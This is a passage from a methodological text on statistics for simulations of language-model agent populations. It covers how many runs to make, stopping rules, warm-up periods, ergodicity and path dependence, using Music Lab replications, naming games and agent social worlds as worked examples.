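The finding that most studies were underpowered depends heavily on the effect size assumed. Secchi and Seri did not know the true effects, so they calculated power for a small one (0.1) and a medium one (0.3). Three of the experiments compared four configurations with 100 runs per configuration. At the 1% significance level, their power was 16% for the small effect and 99.7% for the medium one. Of all the experiments Secchi and Seri could assess, 73% had power below 90% for the small effect and 29% for the medium one. Many studies could therefore have missed small effects, but the review can't show how many did or whether those effects would have mattered.

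Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, reject significance tests and the associated power calculations for simulations altogether. They argue that power grows with the number of runs, and a researcher can nearly always make more, so two configurations that differ at all will eventually give a *p*-value below any threshold. A small *p*-value then mainly reflects how many runs the researcher made, and readers may mistake it for evidence that the study was well designed.

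This objection to significance testing is strong when runs take little computing. Almost any change to a simulation's inputs shifts the average outcome a little, so 100,000 runs will usually detect a difference even if it is too small to matter. The objection is weaker for language-model agents. Lofgren and colleagues assume that another day or week of computing is usually enough to reach significance, but many agent studies are limited to fewer than 30 runs per configuration. Such studies are much more likely to miss an important difference than to find a trivial one.

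The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Secchi and Seri warn that too many runs can make trivial effects look important, and cite a study with 10,000 runs. Ritter and colleagues regard a simulation as a theory whose predictions the researcher should work out precisely, rather than as a sample of data, but they use power calculations to decide when the predictions are precise enough. A power calculation is useful because it makes the tester choose the smallest difference that matters before seeing the results. The tester can then report the estimated difference with its confidence interval. If the smallest difference that matters is 125 units and the interval runs from −20 to 30 units, the two configurations are practically equivalent, whatever the *p*-value. If the interval runs from −100 to 300 units, the tester needs more runs.

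### Giving both configurations the same seeds

A tester can sometimes make fewer runs by using the same list of seeds for both configurations, a technique called *common random numbers*. In the lake, for example, some seeds will let many agents watch a greedy neighbour, which may lower the stock under any catch limit. Because this effect is present in both runs with the same seed, it largely cancels out when the tester compares the configurations seed by seed.

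The gain depends on how closely the paired outcomes move together. With *n* pairs, the variance of the estimated difference is

(*s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2*ρs*_A*s*_B)/*n*,

where *ρ* is now the correlation between the two runs of a pair. If both configurations have the same standard deviation *s*, this simplifies to 2*s*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, so detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 34 pairs instead of 64 runs of each configuration. With a correlation of 0.8, it takes about 15 pairs. A correlation of zero saves nothing, and a negative one makes the estimate worse than separate seeds would.

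In populations of language-model agents, the correlation between paired runs may be low. The seed often controls the order of turns but not the model's sampling. Even if it controls both, the first agent that acts differently changes what the others read, and from then on the same random draws are applied to different probabilities. An extra draw in one run can also misalign every later draw. Giving the turn order, the network and each agent separate random number generators prevents this misalignment, but the agents' histories can still diverge. If early chance events in the model's sampling determine a run's outcome, little correlation may remain by the last round. A tester can check this by calculating *ρ* from pilot pairs.

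Pairing also changes which test is appropriate. A permutation test on *n* pairs swaps labels only within each pair, which allows 2^*n* labellings. Five pairs allow 32, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and a tester needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. An unpaired test of five runs against five with separate seeds can reach 0.0079.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 30 paired seeds per comparison. In one experiment, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive format lowered cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). Thirty pairs were more than enough to detect an effect this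 large, but its size remained uncertain by about 13 points either way.

### Outcomes that never appear

A tester may also want to know whether something can happen at all, such as a collapse in a configuration that looks safe. If an outcome has probability *p* in each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest probability that is still compatible with never having seen the outcome, at 95% confidence:

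*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 runs without a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The 45% limit given earlier for five crime-free runs of the Claude town comes from the same formula.

For a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of runs, 299 if it occurs in 1%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. For the lake, 2,995 runs would take 15 million model calls. At that point, it is worth searching for the outcome deliberately or branching new runs off those that come close to it.

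The bound applies only to the configuration tested. Thirty runs without a collapse, all using one model and one set of prompts, put an upper bound on the collapse rate for that model and those prompts, but the bound no longer holds if a persona is reworded.

### Running until the numbers settle

Some researchers add runs until a statistic stops changing, instead of calculating the number of runs in advance. Lorscheid and colleagues proposed such a rule for agent-based models in 2012, using the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The researcher calculates it for larger and larger sets of runs and stops when the change from one set to the next falls below a chosen limit and stays there. If sets of 10, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs give coefficients of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21, and the limit is 0.01, then 1,000 runs are enough. If the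 study measures several outcomes, the researcher uses the largest number of runs that any of them requires.

However, the result depends on how far the average lies from zero. Suppose a calm version of the lake ends with 900 units on average and a standard deviation of 60, so the coefficient of variation is 0.067. A second tester, who records the units missing from a full lake instead, gets an average of 100 with the same standard deviation, so the coefficient is 0.6. If further runs change the estimated standard deviation from 60 to 54, the coefficient falls by 0.007 for the first tester, which is within the limit, and by 0.06 for the second, which is far outside it. The first tester therefore stops and the second continues, even though their runs contain the same information.

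Lofgren and colleagues propose a similar rule, the Ω test, to replace power calculations. It has five steps:

1. Make at least 30 runs.
2. For every outcome, calculate *Z* = 100 × *s*²/*ȳ*, the variance divided by the average, as a percentage.
3. Make one more run, recalculate *Z*, and note how much it changed.
4. Repeat until the change has stayed below a threshold Ω for a fixed number of runs in a row.
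5. Stop when this is true of every outcome.

They want researchers to set the threshold in advance and report it with the resulting number of runs. This would be better than picking a round number, but the test has two mathematical problems.

One problem is that *Z* depends on the units of measurement. The variance is in squared units, so dividing it by the average gives a quantity in the original units rather than a true percentage. If the lake's final stock has an average of 600 units and a standard deviation of 250, *Z* is about 10,400. If the tester records the same stock as a fraction of the lake's capacity, the average is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.25 and *Z* is 10.4. The same threshold is a thousand times stricter in the first case, so it can't serve as a universal standard. Dividing the variance by the square of the average would remove the units, but the result would still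 depend on where the scale's zero is set, as the coefficient of variation does.

The more serious problem is that a small change from one run to the next does not mean the estimate is precise. Adding a run with outcome *y* changes the variance by

(*y* − *ȳ*)²/(*n* + 1) − *s*²/*n*.

Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, because each new run makes up a smaller share of the total. The error of the estimate shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. For a bell-shaped outcome, the 101st run typically changes the variance by about 1.4%, while the estimate still has a standard error of about 14%. After 1,000 runs, the figures are 0.14% and 4.5%. The average behaves the same way. The changes will therefore eventually fall below any threshold, but the tester can infer little about the remaining error from this without also taking the number of runs into account.

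Runs made after this point can still be informative, especially about rare outcomes, although Lofgren and colleagues write that they yield no further insight. If the lake collapses in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 runs contain no collapse. The variance may look settled until the first collapse abruptly changes it. The rule based on the coefficient of variation is less prone to this problem if the researcher compares sets that differ by hundreds of runs, as in the example above.

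### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A stopping rule can instead use the width of the confidence interval, which does measure precision. The program MultiVeStA applies such a rule, and Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, connected it to NetLogo, a widely used platform for building agent-based models. The user chooses a confidence level and a maximum width. MultiVeStA makes a first block of runs, 20 by default, and calculates a confidence interval for every time step. It accepts the estimates whose intervals are narrow enough and makes further blocks of runs for the rest until every interval is within the maximum width.

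They tested it on Artificial Anasazi, a model of households in an Arizona valley between 800 and 1350. They required 99% intervals no more than 10 households wide. About 20 runs were enough for the first hundred simulated years, when the population was stable, but the volatile period from 1050 to 1150 needed between 100 and 600 runs. An earlier study had used 15 runs throughout. With 15 runs, the intervals for the volatile period were so wide that they contained the historical population. A researcher could have concluded that the model matched history, but the extra runs showed that the model's average differed from the historical figure in those years.

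Checking the results repeatedly does little harm under this rule, because the decision to stop depends on the width of the interval, not on whether the result is interesting. Adding runs until a *p*-value falls below 0.05 would be a serious mistake, because a tester who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

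The rule is less safe for yes-or-no outcomes, because the first block may happen to contain only one result. If 10% of runs collapse, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 20 do. The estimated standard deviation and the width of the interval are then zero, so the formula calls for no more runs. The 3/*n* bound is more sensible here, because it shows that the collapse rate could still be as high as 15%. For such outcomes, a tester should set a minimum number of runs based on the rarest event of interest.

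### Run length and warm-up

Runs that are too short can give the wrong answer no matter how many the tester makes. Suppose the fifty agents each take 1.52 units per round, slightly more than the 1.5 per agent that the lake can replace. The stock then falls very slowly while it is near 500. After 100 rounds, about 560 units remain and the stock seems to have levelled off. The lake collapses around round 168, so a tester who made a thousand runs of 100 rounds would see it survive in all of them.

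Pangallo and colleagues found a similar problem in a published analysis of the Alpha Birds model. This model simulates birds that live in groups where only the dominant pair breeds. Other birds sometimes leave to look for a vacant position elsewhere, which raises their risk of dying. The earlier researchers made 10 runs for each of 121 parameter settings, and each run lasted 22 simulated years. They discarded the first two years as a *warm-up*, the period when the results still reflect the starting conditions.

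The number of runs needed varied widely between settings. Ten runs usually gave the precision that Pangallo and colleagues wanted when the survival probability was near 95% or 100%. With a survival probability of 97% and a 25% chance of scouting, the three outcomes needed 90, 100 and 110 runs. One setting without scouting needed 350. Most of the settings that needed many runs were near the boundary between survival and extinction, where chance matters most.

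The two-year warm-up distorted the results more than the small number of runs did. With it, the average population appeared to rise smoothly as the survival probability increased. MultiVeStA instead divides a run into batches of time steps and extends the warm-up until the batches follow a stable distribution. With this longer warm-up, the smooth rise became a sharp jump at a survival probability of 97%, with the birds dying out below that value and surviving above it. Many populations counted as living in the shorter runs were slowly dying out. For some settings, extinction took so long that the program ran out of memory before it could confirm a steady state.

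Discarding early rounds as a warm-up makes sense only when the question is about long-run behaviour. The final stock after round 100, for example, is an outcome at a fixed time, so every round before it is part of the history under study. If agents will work together for an hour and then be shut down, the early rounds may be all that matters.

With a fixed compute budget, a tester must also choose between more runs and longer ones. If every round uses the same amount of compute, 100 runs of 100 rounds use as much as 10 runs of 1,000. One established method uses a single long run, cuts it into batches, and treats each batch as a roughly separate observation. This works only if every run eventually passes through the same range of states. Once a population has agreed on a name or emptied its lake, a tester learns nothing about the other possible endings from further rounds. Pangallo and colleagues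 leave models with several possible endings to future work. For such models, a tester should first make the runs long enough to reach an ending, then use the remaining compute for more runs.

A few very long runs can help determine how long the other runs should be. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a language model talk without a set topic and measured how far the meaning of the conversation moved from its starting point. They made three runs of 1,000 rounds for each of five models, then used runs of 200 rounds for most of their tests of possible remedies. Predictions from the first 50 rounds of where the distance would level off had an average error of 0.060, about a third of the average distance of 0.192 in the second half of the runs. Short runs therefore gave a rough estimate of this outcome, but they would have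 been misleading about the growth of the agents' vocabulary, which followed a reference curve at first and clearly departed from it only after about 500 rounds.

### How many runs recent studies made

The table applies the formulas above to typical numbers of runs. The two columns measured in standard deviations assume roughly bell-shaped outcomes and separate seeds.

| Runs per configuration | 95% interval for the average (± standard deviations) | Difference detected with 80% power (standard deviations) | Highest possible rate of an outcome never seen |
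|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.0% |

Most recent studies of AI agents fall in the upper half of this table. Kong and colleagues made three runs per condition. That is very few for one of their main measures, the difference in meaning between separate runs, because three runs form only three pairs. When they repeated the measurement with six runs per model, which form 15 pairs, the uncertainty decreased. Zheng and colleagues made three to eight runs per condition in their experiment with copied agents. They present the comparison of three runs with three as exploratory because no exact test could have reached the 5% level. Their main effect was about one standard deviation across individual agents. Averaging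 over eight agents removes much of the individual variation, so the effect was much larger relative to the spread between runs, and comparing eight runs with five was enough to detect it.

Some researchers copy the number of runs from an earlier experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* describes eight separate populations per condition for each of 13 models, following Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs in eight parallel online markets. Using the same number makes the results easier to compare with those from people, but it does not guarantee enough precision for language models. For the condition without social influence, the researchers ran only one population of 1,440 agents and split it at random into halves of 720, a thousand times. This is a valid way to save runs, because agents that can't see one another's choices don't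 influence one another. It would not work in the other conditions, where both halves of a population share the same history.

In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulated the control-room teams in two nuclear accidents, with 30 runs for Three Mile Island and 20 for Chernobyl. They explain that they weighed the cost of the model calls against the variation they expected, which was greater for the longer Three Mile Island scenario. This reasoning is sound, although they did not calculate a target precision.

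Software could not read the final reports of seven Three Mile Island runs and one Chernobyl run, which left 23 and 19 usable runs. Ten runs of each scenario met all the criteria for resembling the real accident, or 43.5% and 52.6% of the usable runs. The 95% intervals are roughly 26% to 63% and 32% to 73%, so these runs can't show which accident the simulation reproduces better. The lost runs add uncertainty because they may differ from the others. The Three Mile Island rate would have been 57% if all seven lost runs had met the criteria, and 33% if none had. A tester who expects to lose a fifth of the runs should plan for a quarter more than the formula requires, and should report how many were lost.

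Many researchers give no reason for the number of runs they make, a problem that predates language models. Ritter and colleagues examined papers from a 2004 conference on simulating human thought. More than a third did not state the number of runs, and the only reasons given for it were to match the number of human participants or to get stable results.

Configurations whose outcomes vary more need more runs to reach the same precision. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs per condition for each of four models. When they changed how the prompt presented the history of the game, the largest change in cooperation was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller change was statistically significant but the larger one was not, presumably because Gemini's runs varied more. A tester with a budget of 240 runs for eight configurations might therefore start with ten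 runs of each, then give most of the remaining 160 to the configurations whose outcomes vary most.

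## Whether repeated runs end in the same place

Repeated runs of one configuration may all end alike, or they may end in several different places depending on early events. In the second case, the average over runs can be far from the result of almost every single run, and more runs only make the estimate of that average more precise. Populations of language-model agents show both patterns, often at once. The general form of the outcome tends to repeat, while the song, name or pair of agents that prevails changes from run to run.

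To show path dependence, a tester needs evidence that early chance events still influence the outcome much later. Differences between runs are not enough by themselves. The number of heads in a hundred coin tosses also varies from run to run, even though the tenth toss has no effect on the ninetieth.

### An urn with no typical run

The Pólya urn is a simple process in which early random draws have a lasting effect. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. Drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw, much as one agent's visible choice can make the next agent more likely to choose the same thing.

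The first ball is white with probability 1/2. If it is white, the urn then holds two white balls and one black, so the second ball is white with probability 2/3. Two white draws therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two black draws have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one draw of each colour, so after two draws the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three white balls out of four. In general, after *n* draws, every number of white balls from 1 to *n* + 1 has probability 1/(*n* + 1).

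The average share of white balls is one half at every step. Yet after 1,000 draws, only about 10% of urns are between 45% and 55% white. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, more than 99% of runs would fall in that range. Each urn does settle down, because one more ball matters less and less as the urn fills, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Nothing pulls it back towards one half. If *w* of the *N* balls are white, the expected share after the next draw is

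(*w*/*N*) × (*w* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *w*/*N*) × *w*/(*N* + 1) = *w*/*N*,

which is simply the current share.

Most of the variation in the final share between runs comes from the first few draws. The first *n* draws account for *n*/(*n* + 2) of the variance, which is a third for the first draw alone, 83% for the first ten and 94% for the first thirty.

Small changes to the urn alter how its runs spread out. If it starts with ten balls of each colour, 95% of runs settle between about 29% and 71% white. The starting balls act like preferences that agents bring with them, and the stronger these preferences are, the less early luck matters. If the chance of drawing a colour instead grows with the square of its number of balls, then from some point on, every draw is the same colour. The runs then form two groups, one approaching all white and the other all black.

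### One long run against many short ones

A process is *ergodic* if the average over time in one sufficiently long run approaches the average over many runs. A tester can then replace many runs with a single long one. The Pólya urn is not ergodic, because each long run approaches its own final share of each color and gives no information about where other runs settle.

Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2020), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, turned this definition into an automatic test, which they added to the program MultiVeStA. It has four steps:

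1. Estimate the long-run average twice to the same precision, once from a single long run and once from many shorter runs, after discarding the warm-up.
2. If either estimate fails to settle, stop, because the process may have no long-run average.
3. If the two estimates differ by more than the chosen precision, conclude that the process is probably not ergodic.
4. If they agree, check whether the averages of the separate runs follow a bell curve, as they should for an ergodic process.

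Vandin and colleagues tried the test on a simulated betting market. Two traders bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 45%. One believes the probability is 20% and the other believes it is 50%, and they differ in how much risk they accept. The order of the outcomes determines which trader ends up with all the money, and the price settles at that trader's belief. Vandin and colleagues added random noise to the reported price to make the two endings harder to spot.

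One long run gave an average price of 0.498, while 2,604 shorter runs gave 0.426. The gap is much larger than the chosen precision of 0.01, so the test correctly detected the problem. If all the runs had settled, about a quarter of them ended near 0.2 and the rest near 0.5, so the average doesn't describe where any of them ended. In a control version where both traders keep some money, the two methods gave 0.4027 and 0.4035.

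Comparing the two averages can miss a rare ending. If 2% of runs settled at 0.2 and the rest at 0.5, the average over runs would be 0.494, within 0.01 of the 0.5 that a long run would most likely give. The bell-curve check would probably catch the outlying runs, but only if the tester had made enough runs to include some. With 20 runs, there is a 67% chance that none ends at 0.2.

A slow process can also look like an extra ending. Vandin and colleagues re-analysed an earlier study of a related market with three traders, in which the researchers had discarded the first 90,000 steps of each run as a warm-up. When the event had a true probability of 60%, all three traders seemed to survive, with 9%, 52% and 39% of the money. But the warm-up takes more than four million steps, and by then the first trader has slowly lost everything.

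Few testers can run language-model agents for millions of steps, so for most agent populations the useful question is how often each ending occurs within the period of interest.

### Music Lab with language models

Salganik, Dodds and Watts designed their 2006 online experiment, Music Lab, to measure path dependence among people. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In eight separate "worlds", they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. In a ninth, they chose without this information. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then with a list sorted by downloads. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially when the list was sorted.

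In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to the song's count, which the next agent saw.

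Each model had 17 worlds, with 12,960 agents in total:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

The main measure of path dependence is *unpredictability*, which comes from the original Music Lab. Let *p*_j(*i*) be song *i*'s share of all recommendations in world *j*. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, and the song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share over those pairs:

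*u*(*i*) = (1/28) × Σ |*p*_j(*i*) − *p*_k(*i*)|.

The overall unpredictability *U* is the average of *u*(*i*) over the 48 songs. Comparing random halves of the independent world gives a baseline for the unpredictability due to sampling alone.

Under strong influence, *U* averaged 0.0239 over the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 for independent agents. These values look small because each song's average share is only 0.021. Multiplying *U* by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds with the same model and songs match. That share is about 57% under strong influence and 7% for independent agents.

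Making sampling less random did not make the worlds more alike. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight models without built-in reasoning, *U* rose slightly, from 0.0292 to 0.0306. This fits the explanation that most of the difference between worlds comes from feedback between agents rather than the randomness of each reply. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered *U* to 0.0201, but it lowered the independent baseline even more, so the worlds became less predictable relative to that baseline.

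A second measure compares each world with the independent one. If *q*(*i*) is a song's share among independent agents, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × log[*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)].

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The two measures can give different results. If all eight worlds made the same mediocre song a hit, *D* would be high but *U* would be low, because every world would have the same wrong outcome. In this experiment, both rose. Under strong influence, models without built-in reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did.

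To check directly for the influence of early choices, the third test correlates each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. The later shares exclude the first 30 agents' recommendations, because counting them twice would itself create a correlation. For comparison, the team also correlated the songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world, which measure intrinsic appeal.

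| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

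The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the songs' later shares almost perfectly and the songs' appeal predicted them poorly. However, those agents could already see one another's recommendations, so the test shows that the ranking had formed by the thirtieth agent but not which agents caused it. The correlations also pool 48 songs from each of eight worlds, and Hashemi and colleagues report them without significance tests because these 384 values are not independent.

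The last test checks whether early mistakes fade. The team split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched the independent ranking. A closer match in the later half means that early mistakes were fading. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The mistakes might still have faded in longer runs.

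The evidence for path dependence in these populations is strong, because each model's worlds differed far more than its independent agents did. The comparison with people is weaker, because people heard music and chose whether to download it, while agents read lyrics and gave recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, and the songs were different. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when no counts were shown, so part of their apparent herding under strong influence may come from the layout. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap between people and language models.

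Not every model shows this gap. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to be more predictable, and the team expects models to become even less susceptible on simple tasks like this one. But more capable models did not reliably correct themselves once a world had gone wrong.

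### Ten runs of one social world

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, found much more agreement between runs. Their world has 50 agents with fixed personas and lasting memories, all using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The agents have no task. They can post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats, and they decide whom to contact. The team ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 simulated hours in total. The runs differed only in random sampling and the resulting timing of the agents' turns.

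All ten runs followed the same general pattern. Almost all agents were in contact with many others in the first hours, then most pairs fell silent and a few kept talking. Alisch and colleagues call two agents a sustained pair if they are in contact for at least seven hours in a row. On average, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs met this definition.

Across the ten runs, 32 of 37 measures of the population were stable, including the density of the network and the rate at which pairs stop talking. But the definition of "stable" is generous, since it includes any measure whose standard deviation between runs is less than 0.71 times its average. A lake that ended with 840 units in seven runs and collapsed in the other three would count as stable, because its standard deviation would be 0.69 times its average. Most of the measures varied much less than this limit allows. Of the 31 that the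 team plotted, the median ratio was 0.17 and none exceeded 0.5.

This ratio is the coefficient of variation, so it has the same weakness as the stopping rules based on it. It depends on how far the average is from zero. The chance that a silent pair stays silent for another hour has a ratio of 0.004, which looks very stable. The chance that the pair starts talking again is one minus the chance that it stays silent, but its ratio is about 0.29. The five measures that failed are mostly tendencies of similar agents to connect, and their averages are close to zero. A tendency that is absent in every run can fail the criterion even though the runs agree.

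Alisch and colleagues also asked whether the same pairs form in different runs. Some agents form more partnerships than others, so a few pairs would recur even if agents chose their partners at random. To account for this, they shuffled the partners within each run while keeping each agent's number of sustained partners the same. They repeated this 400 times and counted how many pairs recurred.

| Sustained in at least | Pairs observed | Expected if partners are shuffled |
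|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 runs | 544 | 549 |
| 2 of 10 runs | 174 | 189 |
| 3 of 10 runs | 56 | 53 |
| 4 of 10 runs | 23 | 12 |
| 5 of 10 runs | 6 | 2 |

Twenty-three pairs of agents formed in at least four runs, about 1.9 times as many as expected by chance. Fewer than 1 in 400 shuffles would produce that many, so some agents seem to suit each other. But these pairs are a small minority of the 544 that formed at least once, 370 of which formed in only one run.

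Testing the agents could have changed the runs, because any question put to an agent becomes part of its history. The team avoided this by copying every agent's complete state at eleven scheduled times and giving the personality tests to the copies. The original agents continued with no record of the questions. A tester can use the same method to ask copies of the fishing agents what they plan to do, without prompting the originals to think about it.

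Several results depended on the model or the personas. The team made ten more runs with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the same personas. No single pair formed in four or more of these runs, although an excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7 such pairs. Three other sets of personas, with five runs each, showed no excess either, but this is weaker evidence because five runs would usually have been too few to detect the excess in the original configuration. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average agent kept up contact with 39 of the 49 others, so few pairs could stand out.

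A single run can also mislead about which agents pair up. In the original configuration, two agents that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met were about 1.29 times as likely as other pairs to become a sustained pair. The ratio was 1.39 in the first Llama run, so the effect seemed to carry over, but the average over all ten Llama runs was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

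### How both results can hold

Hashemi's team asked which song wins, while most of Alisch's measures describe the shape of a network regardless of who holds which position in it. Ye and colleagues warned that a stable overall pattern can hide changes at lower levels. Two worlds can therefore be equally dominated by a few hits and still have entirely different hits. When Alisch and colleagues looked at particular pairs, most of them changed from run to run, as the hit songs did.

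The type of feedback probably matters too. In the song experiment, every agent sees the same counts, so one early lead can influence all later agents. In the social world, agents respond mainly to the posts and messages they happen to read. An early friendship may change a lot for the two agents involved, but it has less effect on an average over 1,225 pairs. Neither team tested this explanation directly. One test would be to add a public ranking of the most popular agents to the social world and see whether its runs become less alike.

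In naming games, a simpler setting, we can likewise predict that a population will agree on a name, though only the odds of which name. In one version of the game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, agents chose from ten names and remembered their last five encounters. Every population agreed on one name, usually within 15 rounds, and then kept it. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning name varied between runs, but some names won much more often than others.

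These odds can differ from the preferences of a single agent. With only two names, M and Q, agents without memories showed no significant preference. An agent nearly always repeated its name after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry gave M an advantage that grew with every round. Such a bias can lead nearly all runs to the same ending, so agreement between runs does not mean that interaction had no effect.

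The survivors varied more from run to run in a simulated prehistoric society. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started each run with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern in return, and universal agents about everyone. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type can survive in a run.

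| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each type of agent survived in some of the eight baseline runs and died out in others, even though only the seed differed. The final population size varied less, at about 12 agents, give or take two. A single run would have given a reliable idea of how many agents survive, but not of which types.

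Zhou and colleagues conclude that the winning type depends on the setting, and they explain why each type succeeds or fails in each setting. The counts are too small to support most of these explanations. The largest contrast is that kin-focused agents survived in six of eight baseline runs and none of the four with scarce food. If scarce food made no difference, a contrast at least this large in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time, and the table allows many such comparisons. There is better evidence that selfish agents do badly overall, since they survived in only four of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents.

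An average over runs would hide this kind of variation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports how common different strategies were, averaged over 100 runs, after cultural evolution, in which agents copy successful others. In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated and welfare collapsed in all three games, while groups of four did substantially better in two of them. These averages are useful for comparing group sizes, but they do not show whether a strategy was equally common in every population or took over some and vanished from others.

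### Finding the endings

To find out which of these patterns applies, a tester can start by plotting each run as a separate line over time. For the lake, each line would show the remaining stock after each round. Suppose, in another invented example, that the tester makes 40 runs at the standard settings. The stock levels off between 780 and 880 units in 26 of them, and the lake collapses in the other 14. The average final stock is about 540 units, but the tester can see from the plot that no run ended near that figure.

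A run that has not clearly settled, such as one at 500 units after round 100, needs more rounds before its final state counts as an ending.

When a single outcome is measured, clusters of endings often show up in a histogram as groups separated by gaps, but a small number of runs can also leave gaps by chance. The final shares of Pólya urns are spread evenly, with no clusters, yet among ten urns the largest gap between neighbouring values is on average about a quarter of the whole range. A tester who sees a gap in ten runs should do more runs to check whether it fills in.

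If the tester records several outcomes for each run, a clustering algorithm can group runs that ended in similar states. Vandin and colleagues suggest this as a future addition to their program. Most such algorithms will divide any data into groups, so the tester should check that the same groups appear in a fresh set of runs. The groups also depend on which outcomes the tester records. Naming games may form ten clusters if the tester records the name each population agreed on, but they all form one cluster if the tester records only whether the population agreed.

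The report should then give the frequency of each ending with its uncertainty. In the example, the lake collapsed in 35% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. Describing the typical course within each cluster, such as the usual round of collapse or the usual stock in the surviving lakes, is more informative than giving an overall average.

### Branching to find when the outcome was settled

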